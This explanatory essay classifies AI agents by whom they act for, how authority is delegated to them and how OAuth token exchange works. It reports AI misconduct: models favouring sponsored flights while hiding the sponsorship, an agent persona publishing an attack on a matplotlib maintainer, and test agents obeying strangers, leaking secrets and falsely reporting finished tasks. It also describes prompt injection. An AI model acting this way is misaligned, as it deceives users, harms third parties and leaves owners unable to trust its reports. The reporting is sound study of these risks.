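# Kinds of AI agent: whom they act for, what they are bound to, how long they last and who starts the action

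## Two meanings of "agent" and the terms needed

An AI agent is software in which an AI model works towards a goal in a loop, choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. The tools are other programs the model can use, such as a web browser, a search engine or a payment service. Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025, was an early commercial example. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes how Operator typed, clicked and scrolled in a browser to order groceries, reserve restaurant tables and book flights.

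People now use the word "agent" for a browser assistant that works for one person, a background function of a company's software, a product that its supplier runs inside a customer's systems, and a named character with its own mail and payment accounts. These can share a model and most of their code, but they differ in whom they act for, how they receive authority, what their identity is based on, how long they last and who starts their actions.

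Part of the difficulty is that the word "agent" combines two older meanings. In law and economics, an agent acts on behalf of someone else. In computer science, an agent is a system that perceives its surroundings, chooses and acts, whether or not it acts for anyone.

### Acting for somebody

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), a digest of United States common law, defines agency as a fiduciary relationship between two parties. The principal shows that the agent is to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. "Fiduciary" means that the agent owes the principal loyalty and has to put the principal's interests first. An agent in this sense needs a principal but not much independence, so a brilliant trader who invests only her own money is not an agent.

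Because no principal can spell out every step, courts also have to decide what an agent may do without explicit instructions. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2025) imagine an employer who tells an assistant at 3 p.m. that a document must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day. The assistant pays $150 for overnight delivery by FedEx, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. They conclude that the assistant likely had authority to do this because the matter was urgent, the employer gave no further direction and FedEx is an ordinary choice. Authority in this sense depends on what the employer conveyed and what the assistant could reasonably infer from it, not on what the assistant was able to do.

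Economists use "agent" more loosely than lawyers do. Their principal-agent problem arises when one party delegates work to another who knows more about it and may want something different. They apply it to relationships that lawyers would exclude, such as the one between a corporation's shareholders and its directors, which Kolt notes is not "true agency" under the Restatement. Kolt also cites an English judge, Lord Herschell, who complained in 1897 that no word was more constantly abused than "agent".

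Software fits the legal meaning badly. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) singles out consent, because a human agent agrees to work under the principal's control and a program does not. The Restatement's commentary, which Kolt quotes, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, though he adds that it does so only "at present" and that some legal scholars disagree. Desai and Riedl describe a software agent as a tool that augments its user's capacity, whereas a legal agent extends the principal's legal personality. People who speak of an AI agent's principal therefore borrow the structure of the legal relationship but leave open how much of its legal effect applies.

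### Perceiving, choosing and acting

In computer science, an agent need not act on anyone's behalf. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook defined an agent as anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Franklin and Graesser pointed out in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (1996) that this definition makes every program an agent if the environment is whatever supplies the program's input and receives its output.

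Franklin and Graesser compared ten definitions and found that researchers disagreed on basic matters. Three researchers at Apple required persistence, which for them separated an agent from a subroutine, but Russell and Norvig's definition did not. An IBM white paper described agents as working on behalf of a user or another program, while most of the other definitions mentioned no beneficiary. Brustoloni required purposeful action in the real world, which Franklin and Graesser took to exclude all software.

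They proposed defining an agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, so that its acts affect what it senses later. In software, they expected somebody else to have designed in the goals, so "own agenda" did not mean a self-chosen one. They tested the definition on a payroll program, which fails for two reasons. Its output does not normally change its later input, and it runs once and then lies idle until somebody calls it again. A spell checker that runs on request typically fails for the same reasons, but one that monitors typing and corrects errors as they occur might pass. They conceded that a thermostat passes too.

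They saw two common uses of the word behind the competing definitions: one who acts, and one who acts in place of another with permission. Every agent in the second sense is also an agent in the first, but the reverse is not true. The same holds for AI agents, so establishing that a program is an agent in the computing sense does not establish whom it works for or who permitted its acts. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) also separates the two senses. Its technical definition covers systems that plan and act independently, operate without step-by-step human control, and pursue goals with little intervention, whether or not they have any legal authority to act.

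People who build with large language models (LLMs) now use "agent" more narrowly. The software developer Simon Willison crowdsourced 211 definitions on Twitter and used an AI model to sort them into 13 groups before he settled on one. Willison (2025) gives it in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The goal gives the loop a stopping point. He claims agreement only among technical implementers, and warns that business people often use the word to mean a replacement for human staff.

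Willison considered adding that a user sets the goal, but decided against it because one model can already set the goal for another, as when a coding agent hands part of a job to a sub-agent. That is a good reason to keep the definition short, but the definition then does not specify who set the goal or who benefits, and a traveller's assistant and an airline's sales function may differ on both. It also does not require persistence. A loop that books one flight and then ends qualifies, although the Apple researchers might not have called it an agent.

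The adjective "agentic" also has two meanings. Writers on AI usually call a system agentic if it can get on with a task under few instructions. The psychologist Stanley Milgram used the word for nearly the opposite condition. In his experiments on obedience, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks, and many complied. Milgram (1974), in *Obedience to Authority*, held that such a person comes to see himself as "the instrument for carrying out another person's wishes" and no longer feels responsible. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, describe his contrast between this "agentic state" and acting autonomously. Psychologists dispute whether the state explains the results, because fully obedient volunteers later assigned the experimenter only slightly more responsibility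 than themselves. Grzyb and Dolinski still defend the explanation. Either way, Milgram's agentic person resembles the lawyer's agent, who carries out a principal's wishes, far more than the self-directing software now called agentic.

### Model, agent, instance and product

Even in the computing sense, people use "agent" to mean a model, a running copy of a program or a product for sale.

A model is a trained network. A language model takes in text and returns text, so it cannot book a flight on its own. An agent is the model together with the software around it, which Willison calls the harness and others call scaffolding. The harness gives the model a goal and a list of tools. The model returns a request, such as a search for flights to Lisbon on 3 May. The harness runs the search and adds the results to the text, which the model then uses to produce its next request. This repeats until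 the model signals that the task is finished or the harness stops the cycle. Kolt sorts the additions to the model into planning, memory and tool use, and notes that a tool may submit a user's credentials to complete a financial transaction. The model and the agent can come from different developers. For example, OpenAI made GPT-4, and other developers built AutoGPT, a well-known early agent, on top of it.

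*Mind the Gap* (2026) surveys eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks, along with six developers' architectures, and finds that legal definitions consistently conflate what a model can do with how an agent is built. The distinction matters because the same model can sit behind a chat window, where a mistake puts a wrong fare on the screen, or behind a payment tool, where the mistake spends money.

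A running instance is one execution of an agent, with its own goal and its own record of the steps so far. If a thousand people ask for flights at once, a thousand instances of a single agent may be running. The number of agents therefore depends partly on convention. Franklin and Graesser could describe Sumpy, a program that tidied a file system, as either one agent or four, because each of its parts sensed and acted on its own. Blycha and colleagues apply "AI agent" both to a copy that an agent makes of itself and to a system of several agents acting together. Anyone asking which agent made a booking must first specify whether "agent" means the program or one run of it.

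A product is what a company offers under a name, and the name is a poor guide to the underlying system. In March 2025 OpenAI released an Agents SDK, a set of programming libraries that developers use to build their own agents. In July it launched "ChatGPT agent", a feature that operates a web browser. Willison lists both and calls OpenAI the biggest single source of confusion he knows of about the word "agent".

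### Principals, operators and credentials

An AI agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Its operator is whoever runs it and can change or stop it. (OpenAI's product called Operator is unrelated.) A woman who runs an agent on her own laptop to do her own errands is both principal and operator. If she uses an agent on a company's servers, the company is the operator, and whether she is the principal depends on what the company has set the agent up to do.

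To accomplish much, an agent needs access to other systems. Those systems rely on credentials, which are data that prove an identity or a permission, such as a password, cryptographic key, certificate or token. Authentication checks who is requesting access, and authorization determines what they may do. A hotel receptionist authenticates a guest by comparing her face with her passport. The guest's key card carries an authorization to open her room and the gym, but not the room next door. The card works just as well for a stranger who picks it up, so a credential can prove a permission without proving who holds it. Likewise, a guest who has proved her identity may still have no right to enter the kitchen.

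How these checks should work for AI agents remains unsettled. In February, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper on the question, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). One question in NIST's notice of the paper (2026) was what new problems AI agents bring compared with other software. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a talk by co-author Galluzzo (2026). The project aims to adapt existing standards before anyone invents new ones, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. These standards include OAuth, which lets one service grant another limited access to an account, and OpenID Connect, which adds proof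 of who logged in. The project would also look at logs that let an investigator trace an action to the agent's own nonhuman identity and then to the human authority that delegated the permission.

Authorization in this technical sense differs from the authority that courts look for. Suppose the assistant with the urgent document had carried a company card with a $5,000 limit. The assistant could have chartered a plane with it, but the employer's instruction would hardly have covered that. An agent with a valid token can likewise do things its principal never wanted. Blycha and colleagues, who advocate a legal registry for AI agents, argue that current protocols can show that an agent had technical authorization but not who bears legal responsibility for it.

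### One travel program, four deployments

Take a program that books travel. It starts from a destination, a set of dates and a budget. It searches for flights and rooms, compares them, draws up an itinerary, makes the bookings and pays. In each of the four cases below the model is the same and so are the tools, and an engineer who inspected only those would find nothing to tell the cases apart. They differ all the same, because somebody has deployed the program in a different way each time:

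- (a) A traveller named Alice uses the program to book her own trips.
- (b) An airline builds the program into its own application, as one function among others.
- (c) A supplier, or vendor, provides the program as a product that works inside a travel firm's systems.
- (d) The program acts under a persona, a named character that stored files and accounts keep in being, with its own mail account and its own means of payment.

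## Whom an agent acts for

The four travel deployments represent four classes of agent. This working classification draws on several existing schemes, but no published scheme uses exactly these four classes.

- An agent acts for a human when an identifiable person has asked for the act, either at the time or in advance, and the purpose of the act is to serve that person's ends. Alice's agent books her a room in Lisbon because she told it to.
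- An agent acts for an application when it acts under the authority of a deployed system and no individual user stands behind each act. Suppose the airline cancels an evening flight and its software moves 180 people to the next morning's flight before any of them has asked. An application has no ends of its own, so the principal is the organisation that deployed it.
- An agent acts for a vendor when the company that supplied it keeps some control over it, and an interest in what it does, after a customer has adopted it. Merely selling the software is not enough. A supplier that can change the travel firm's agent overnight and takes a fee on every room it books meets the definition.
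- An agent acts under a persona when it deals with other people as a named character, which stored files and accounts keep the same from one day to the next.

The human and application classes exclude each other, because a single act either has an individual user behind it or does not. Either class can be combined with the vendor and persona classes. For example, Alice might have an agent that writes to hotels as "Marta from Alice's office" and runs on the servers of a company that earns commission. That agent acts for a human and a vendor, under a persona. The persona class differs from the others because outsiders identify the agent by a character's name, which may give no indication of whom the agent serves.

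### Published schemes

Companies that sell identity and access software have published their own schemes for classifying agents. These schemes are good evidence of how the companies sort agents for their products, but weaker evidence of how others should sort them.

*An Identity Security taxonomy for Agentic AI*, by Srinivas of the password-management company 1Password, sorts agents by how they reach other software, where they run and whom they run on behalf of. An agent may run for an employee, for the company's internal purposes, or for the company in a customer-facing product. The employee's agent matches the human class, and the company's agents mostly match the application class. The scheme has no place for a private person such as Alice, who is booking a holiday. However, when Srinivas applies it to a 1Password feature that fills in passwords for browser agents, "customer" appears as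 a possible answer alongside employee and company, and the practical difference is whose vault the credentials come from. An agent can use Alice's password while serving somebody else, so the source of the credentials doesn't always show whom the agent acts for, though the distinction is a natural one for a company that stores credentials.

Ping Identity, which sells software for managing logins and permissions, has used two sets of four agent types. *Agent Types*, a page of its developer documentation, starts with the personal agent, which comes from a third party and works for a user, as when someone asks ChatGPT for flight deals. The other types are a company's assistant for consumers, its assistant for employees, and the "digital worker", which does internal tasks under its own identity. Ping calls personal agents "unmanaged" and the rest "managed" because the documentation addresses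 the companies that personal agents deal with. A personal agent is unmanaged from an airline's point of view even if its user watches every step.

Ping executives presented the other set at the company's conference in Austin on 1 and 2 September 2026, according to the trade publication SC Media. "Employee agents" help one person with their work. "Partner agents" use that person's credentials to act in their online accounts. "Workload agents" do tasks on cloud platforms that the enterprise manages, and "SaaS-embedded agents" run inside a supplier's online software, such as those Salesforce builds into its product. Unlike the set in the documentation, this one includes the vendor class, but it has no obvious place for a company's customer-facing chatbot. In the documentation, a digital assistant is an agent that a company owns and controls, whereas SC Media equates the "digital assistant agents"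 of one conference talk with partner agents, which use a person's login.

Mogull (2026), chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, asks in *Islands of Agents* who the principal is for each type of agent. For an agent on a personal computer, it is the user. For an agent inside a supplier's platform, it may be the user or the platform, and the enterprise that bought it "often can't tell the difference". For an autonomous agent that an enterprise runs itself, Mogull says the principal is sometimes the agent. This last answer uses "principal" as security engineers do, to mean any identity that can hold permissions. An agent can be a principal in that sense without being the party whose ends it serves.

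Some writers on AI safety take seriously the idea that an agent might serve itself. They divide agents by whether they work for an organisation, an individual principal or themselves, and then by how freely they can act without instructions. A customer-service bot works for an organisation and has little freedom, while a personal assistant that runs errands unprompted works for an individual principal and has a lot. The examples of agents working for themselves are programs that have stored memory and a character file and run without direct human input, which makes them similar to the persona class. Whether such a program really lacks a principal is a factual question, and the matplotlib case described below is one of the few public cases with enough evidence to examine it.

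### Five tests

Five questions help identify whom a deployed agent acts for: who instructs it, who benefits from it, who owns it, who can stop it, and who answers for the harm it causes. If Alice wrote the travel program herself and ran it with her own model on her own laptop, the answer to all five would be Alice. In most deployments, the five questions don't all have the same answer. In the table, a company hosts Alice's agent for her, and the airline's agent is the one that moves passengers after a cancellation.

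| | Alice's hosted agent | The airline's rebooking function | The supplier's product at the travel firm | The persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who instructs it? | Alice | The airline, through rules it wrote beforehand | The firm's staff, within limits the supplier sets | Its operator, mostly through stored files |
| Who benefits? | Alice, and the host if it earns commission | The airline, and usually the passengers | The firm and the supplier | Whoever the operator has in mind, if anyone |
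| Who owns it? | The host owns the software and Alice has an account | The airline | The supplier | The operator, behind accounts in the character's name |
| Who can stop it? | Alice or the host | The airline | The supplier, or the firm by ceasing to use it | The operator, or the sites that host its accounts |
| Who answers for harm? | Unsettled between Alice and the host | The airline | The airline's or hotel's customer will look to the firm, whose contract may pass the cost on | The operator, if anyone can find them |

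The airline's rebooking function comes closest to acting for a single party, but its benefit is still mixed, because a passenger who wanted a refund may be worse off with a seat on the morning flight.

The tests conflict more sharply for the supplier's product. The travel firm tells the product which rooms to book and pays for the result, but the supplier can change how it ranks hotels, and the firm's staff may never notice. The legal definition of agency does not settle which company is the principal, because it assumes that the party an agent acts for also controls the agent. The firm has the better claim to be the party served, but the supplier has much of the control, which is a good reason to record the principal and the operator separately.

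A customer-service agent shows the same disagreement between a company and a member of the public. Ping Identity describes an insurer's chatbot whose customer wants to pay monthly instead of every six months. The chatbot doesn't have permission to make the change, so the customer approves it through a phone notification, and the insurer's systems then update the payment plan. The customer gave both the instruction and the permission, but can only refuse a particular request, whereas the insurer owns the chatbot, monitors it and can switch it off. Both sides are content with monthly payments, so the result here is the same whichever of them the chatbot serves.

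If the customer asks to cancel the policy, the customer is still giving the instructions, but the insurer stands to lose a premium. A chatbot that replies with a discount or a warning about gaps in cover is serving the insurer while appearing to carry out the customer's request. Call-centre employees do the same, and most callers know who pays them. When Air Canada's chatbot harmed a customer by promising a refund policy that did not exist, the airline eventually had to honour the promise, even though it had never instructed the chatbot to make it.

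If the insurer bought the chatbot as part of a supplier's platform, the supplier becomes a third party. Mogull points out that the supplier then controls how the agent's identity and permissions work, and that nobody may be supervising an agent that runs in the background, because the employee who configured it may have left the company. In that case the first test points to someone who is no longer there, although the agent goes on booking, cancelling or refunding.

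### How a user's agent can also serve its vendor

Kolt lists information asymmetry and loyalty among the main problems that agency theory and agency law reveal in AI agents. Information asymmetry makes loyalty hard to check. For example, Alice's agent may look through sixty fares and show her three. She cannot see what it left out unless she repeats the search, which is the work she delegated. Any party that can influence which three fares appear can therefore gain at her expense with little risk that she will notice.

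This can happen even if the agent has no interests of its own, because the vendor can build its own interests into the model's training, the instructions it adds to each conversation, or the list of tools on offer. People who employ human agents usually respond by designing incentives, monitoring the work and enforcing duties after a breach. A travel agent who hides cheaper fares, for example, can lose her bonus or her job, but these penalties don't apply to a program. Kolt argues that the usual remedies may not work well for agents that operate at great speed and scale and make decisions nobody can interpret.

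*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far language models favour a company over the user when their interests conflict. Each model played an agent owned by a flight-booking company that earned commission from certain airlines. Its instructions suggested, but did not require, that it give those airlines priority. A user asked for a flight on a fixed route and date, and the model could recommend a cheaper flight or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. The researchers drew the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial so that a model's preference for a particular brand would not distort the result. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

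Of 23 models, 18 recommended the more expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight 64.1% of the time to users whose messages suggested a privileged occupation and 48.6% of the time to disadvantaged users. Developers have released newer models since, so the individual rates will soon be out of date. The differences between models given the same instruction are more informative, because they mean a company's choice of model partly determines how well its customers are served.

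In a further experiment Wu and colleagues tried to separate a model's concern for the user from its concern for the company. They varied the user's wealth from $400 to $200,000 and the commission from 1% to 20%, and fitted the recommendations to a formula:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β(c₁ − c₂)/w + γrc₂

Here c₁ is the price of the cheaper flight, c₂ the price of the sponsored one, w the user's wealth and r the commission rate. The term α measures a model's general leaning towards the sponsor, β how much it responds to the cost to the user, and γ how much it responds to the company's commission. Almost all models had a moderate to high leaning towards the sponsor. Most also responded to the user's cost, but their response to the commission was less consistent. This looks more like following a line in the instructions than calculating the company's profit. However,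 the researchers note that models which already recommended the sponsor nearly every time had little room to respond to a larger commission.

The models' omissions matter as much as their recommendations. When a user asked to book with a particular airline and the model brought up a sponsored alternative anyway, on average it failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of cases and concealed the price in 21%, though it stated no false facts about either flight. Telling models to consider only the customer's interests reduced sponsored recommendations for many of them, but for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini the rate usually rose, often above 90%.

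There are fair objections to reading this as proof of disloyalty. *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, complains that the study equates the best flight for the user with the cheapest, although a more expensive itinerary is sometimes better on a route such as New York to Mumbai. The agent also belonged to the booking company, which asked it to favour certain airlines, so by the test of ownership it served its principal well. The experiment shows how easily a company can turn a helpful-sounding agent towards its own revenue, but it did not measure how many companies do so.

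Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated parts of the study on ten open-source models and two from OpenAI in *Just Ask for a Table*, and found that its central claims held. They also found that if the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, in a request of about thirty tokens (a token is a word or part of one), sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open-source models and from 53.0% to zero for OpenAI's. The table removes some of the information asymmetry by showing the user both prices. However, it helps only users who think to ask for it, and users who trust the agent have no particular reason to ask. It is also unclear whether it would help against an agent that makes the purchase without first showing the user its choice.

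There is less evidence about real buyers. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises two preregistered experiments by Salvi and colleagues, with 2,012 participants. A chatbot that actively argued for randomly chosen sponsored e-books got far more people to select them than ordinary placement in search results did. But when participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead, those the chatbot had persuaded did not value their books significantly less. People can be easily influenced without being measurably worse off, at least when the product is an inexpensive book.

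A vendor can also shape its agent's choices when there is no sponsor. *The Quiet Bundling*, which reports roughly 3,600 decisions by coding agents, tested whether they favour their own makers. One part gave Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and OpenAI's, Codex, 25 programming tasks that required calling an AI model. When the agents could choose freely, Claude Code used Anthropic's programming library in more than 80% of runs and Codex used OpenAI's almost every time. When they were told, with invented performance figures, that the rival's library was better, Codex mostly switched but Claude Code did not.

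The researchers then ran the same Claude model without the Claude Code software around it. It picked Anthropic's library in only 22% of runs. When the prompt described OpenAI's library as better, it picked Anthropic's in 16% of runs, compared with 88% inside Claude Code. The preference seems to have come mainly from the harness, which included a description of a skill for working with Anthropic's library. The description specified only when to activate the skill and didn't tell the agent to prefer Anthropic, so the vendor's influence may not have been deliberate. The influence also didn't extend to grading code, since neither agent gave better marks to code with its own company's name on it. Even if a developer doesn't care whose library a working program calls, the developer's company will pay the vendor for those calls for as long as the program runs.

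The policy proposals differ on whether a conflict of this kind is acceptable once users know about it. The Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, a report by Sally Hubbard, would accept either agents that work on behalf of users or a guarantee that users understand when an agent works for a corporation. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* argues for holding agents to a fiduciary standard. It answers the objection that nobody understands these systems well enough to ensure loyalty by saying that this would be a reason not to deploy them. A disclosure rule is easier to write, but the models that Wu and colleagues tested left out the sponsorship about two times in three, so a company would have to put the notice on the screen itself rather than rely on the agent to disclose it.

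### Whether a persona acts for itself

In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, proposed a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of matplotlib's volunteer maintainers, closed the proposal because an AI had evidently written it. The account responded with a link to a blog post attacking him for prejudice, as Willison (2026) recorded on 12 February. The agent behind the account was called MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to memory, tools and messaging accounts.

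Shambaugh tells the story in his series of posts *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, which is more reliable than some of the press coverage. He found that Ars Technica had attributed quotations to him that he never wrote, and the outlet admitted that an AI tool had fabricated them.

At first nobody knew who ran the agent MJ Rathbun. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator had given the agent its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine and the general task of finding bugs in science-related projects, submitting fixes and keeping a blog. The agent kept itself going with scheduled reminders that it managed. The operator rotated between models from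 several providers, so no single provider could see everything the agent was doing. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me".

A file named SOUL.md defined the agent's character. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God", contained instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down if it was right, and ended with an invitation to revise the file as the agent learned who it was. The operator did not know when the line about not standing down was added, so the agent may have written some of the instructions it followed.

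Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the post without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human posed as an AI. To support the first explanation, he cites a continuous 59-hour stretch of activity, long posts that appeared faster than a person could have researched them, and the difference between the agent's prose and the operator's misspelt statement. But the operator is anonymous, nobody can verify the statement, and no activity logs exist beyond what GitHub shows. In one line of the statement, read literally, the operator admits to telling the agent what to say, though this is probably a slip for the opposite. A human posing as an AI is also plausible. Shambaugh cites an early estimate that people masquerading as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

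If the likeliest explanation is right, the five tests point only partly to the operator. The operator owned the agent and could have stopped it, but left it running for six days after the attack. The operator gave it its general task, but nobody told it to write the post. It is hard to name anyone who benefited. The post might have served the aim of getting the code accepted, but the operator had no evident stake in that change and matplotlib's users gained nothing. No one answered for the harm, because the operator was anonymous. Shambaugh could only ask the operator to shut the agent down, and the account later became inactive.

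MJ Rathbun's stored goal and touchy character together produced an act that no person had requested. They don't show that it acted for itself, because both were in a text file that the operator had set up and could have rewritten or deleted at any time. A persona's "interests" in this sense are settings. They can remain after the person who chose them stops watching, or drift from what that person chose, which makes the agent's behaviour hard to predict from the operator's wishes even though it still has an operator. For days this agent appeared to have no owner, but it turned out to have one who was not watching it closely. One case cannot prove that every persona has a human behind it.

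### When an agent obeys someone else

An agent may take orders from people other than its owner, even when the owner is attentive. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six OpenClaw agents named Ash, Flux, Jarvis, Quinn, Doug and Mira. Each ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, where it could run commands and rewrite its own instructions. Each also had persistent memory, an email account and access to Discord, a group-chat service. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty researchers talked to the agents, some in good faith and some trying to trick or break them.

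The study separates three roles. The owner sets up the agent, administers it and can withdraw its permissions. The provider supplies the model and shapes its behaviour through training. A non-owner is anyone else who talks to the agent. In the travel example, Alice would be the owner and the company that trained the model would be the provider. A hotel clerk who replies to the agent's email would be a non-owner.

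Shapira and colleagues report eleven case studies of failure. In one, agents complied with instructions from non-owners, and in another, someone posed as an owner by exploiting the way agents recognised their owners. In other cases, agents disclosed sensitive information, wasted computing resources and spread libel among themselves. One agent had no tool for deleting a message, so it disabled its own email client to protect a secret, but did not properly check that the information was gone. In several cases agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the machine showed otherwise, so an owner who relied on their reports would have been misinformed.

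Agents did better in five further cases. They refused to help forge an email, resisted an attempt at manipulation and once warned each other about a suspicious request. The researchers were looking for weaknesses, and a single failure by an agent proves that a weakness exists, so the eleven cases do not measure how often an agent obeys the wrong person. They do show that agents sometimes do so in a setting much like home use, where strangers can write to them.

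This may be because a language model receives its owner's instructions, a stranger's email and the contents of a web page as text in the same input. A message may display the owner's name, but the name does not prove the sender's authority. *Agents of Chaos* places its agents at the third of six levels of autonomy. Agents at this level can carry out well-defined sub-tasks but cannot reliably recognise when to hand a decision back to a human.

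*ClawSafety* (2026), which used the case studies to guide the design of its own safety benchmark, concludes from them that agents lack a reliable "stakeholder model" for telling an owner's instructions from other people's. On that view, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, is a structural weakness rather than an ordinary bug. The refusals show that agents sometimes recognize when an instruction isn't the owner's, but an owner cannot count on it. A hotel clerk who writes "Alice has asked me to change the card on file" may succeed with one agent and fail with another.

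## How authority is delegated to an agent

A hotel that receives a request from Alice's agent does not know what she told the agent to do. It has only the credential that came with the request, and that credential can present the agent in one of three ways:

- Under impersonation, the credential identifies only Alice. The agent uses her password, her logged-in browser or a token in her name, and the hotel treats the request as hers.
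- Under delegation, the credential identifies the agent as acting for Alice.
- Under its own authority, the agent presents a credential that identifies only itself. The airline's rebooking function, for example, logs in to the reservation system under its own name.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines impersonation and delegation. An agent that impersonates a user has all the user's rights within some defined context, and a recipient of its token cannot tell it apart from the user. An agent with delegated authority keeps its own identity, and the recipient understands that it represents the user. The standard mentions a party acting on its own behalf only as a case that neither term covers.

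The hotel can tell that an agent is involved if the agent uses a delegation token, but not if it uses a token that impersonates Alice. This matters if the hotel has to investigate a disputed booking or wants to refuse agents. Either kind of token can give broad or limited access. A token that impersonates Alice can, for example, expire after an hour or work only once.

The same agent can also switch between arrangements, for instance by searching fares under its own account and then booking under Alice's. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (South, 2025), notes that this hybrid behaviour makes identity harder to manage.

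### Exchanging one token for another

In the usual OAuth process, Alice logs in to a service, approves a list of permissions, and the agent receives an access token. Token exchange starts from a token that already exists and produces a new one for a different use. An authorization server, the system that issues tokens, handles it as follows:

1. The agent sends the server a subject token, which identifies the party on whose behalf it is asking. Here that is Alice.
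2. It can add an actor token, which identifies the party that will use the new token. Without an actor token the server cannot issue a delegation token, only one that impersonates Alice.
3. It can specify the service where it wants to use the new token and the permissions it wants there, which OAuth calls scopes.
4. The server validates the tokens and applies its own policy. Alice's token may contain a "may_act" claim that lists who is allowed to act for her.
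5. If the request passes, the server issues the new token, usually with an expiry time. In one of the standard's examples the token lasts a minute.

The server can also require the requester to authenticate. Jones and colleagues warn that without this requirement, anyone who obtains a stolen token can exchange it for others.

Suppose Alice tells her agent at noon to make one booking for under $600 within 15 minutes. The agent finds a room, and at 12:05 it calls a payment subagent, a separate program that handles cards. The travel agent already has a token with Alice as the subject and itself as the actor. It passes that token to the subagent, which presents it to the authorization server as the subject token, together with an actor token of its own. The server then issues a token for the payment service. In the common JSON Web Token format, a list of statements called claims, it would look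 like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "authorization-server",
  "aud": "payment-service",
  "sub": "alice",
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "nbf": 1793534700,
  "exp": 1793535300,
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-subagent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "travel-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The "iss" claim identifies the issuer, and "aud" identifies the service that should accept the token. The two long numbers are times in seconds, ten minutes apart, so the token works from 12:05 until Alice's deadline at 12:15. Alice remains the subject ("sub") however many agents join the chain. The outer "act" claim identifies the current actor, the payment subagent, and the claim nested inside it identifies the previous actor, the travel agent.

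When deciding whether to allow access, the standard requires the payment service to consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors, listed in the nested claim, are "informational only". The payment service therefore cannot follow the standard and also reject a payment because the nested claim names the travel agent. The authorization server is better placed to refuse, because the travel agent was still the current actor in the token that the subagent handed in.

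An actor's entry cannot have its own expiry time or audience either, because the standard gives those claims no meaning inside "act". The finished token therefore cannot record that Alice gave the travel agent 15 minutes and that the subagent received only 10.

### Which limits fit in a token

Some of Alice's instructions fit into standard claims and others do not.

| What Alice wants | Standard claim | What else it needs |
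|---|---|---|
| The agents act for her under their own names | `sub` and `act` | A server willing to issue delegation tokens |
| The payment happens by 12:15 | `exp` | Nothing |
| The token works only at the payment service | `aud` | Nothing |
| The agent can pay but not change her account | `scope` | A service that defines such a scope |
| The price is under $600 | None | An extra claim that the server writes and the service checks |
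| There is only one booking | None | A system that counts bookings |
| The room is one she would like | None | Judgement |

A scope is a word or short string whose meaning each service defines. An authorization server could create one called "pay-under-600", but another company's payment service could not interpret it. Each scope in a token request also applies to every service the request names. If an agent requests one token with the scopes "search" and "pay" for both an airline and a hotel, it requests permission to search and pay at both, even if it only needs to search at the airline. The agent can avoid this by requesting two separate tokens.

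Limiting the travel agent to one booking is difficult because a token exchange does not normally invalidate the token that the agent hands in. The agent could exchange the same token again for a second payment token. The standard allows for single-use tokens, but some system still has to record which ones agents have used.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a review of recent research, describes two designs that address these gaps. Bounded Agents tracks a session's history and budget and rejects prohibited combinations of actions. SUDP ties the user's approval to a standardised description of an operation, and a separate custodian holds the credentials and carries out only the operation that matches that description. With a design like SUDP, Alice could approve a $540 payment to a particular hotel, and the agent would never hold a credential that could pay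 anyone else. However, she would have to be available to approve the payment, which people use agents partly to avoid.

### Narrowing and revoking authority along a chain

Authority should narrow, or at least not widen, as it passes down a delegation chain. If S₀ is the set of actions Alice permits, S₁ the set the travel agent receives and S₂ the set it passes to the subagent, then the rule is:

S₂ ⊆ S₁ ⊆ S₀

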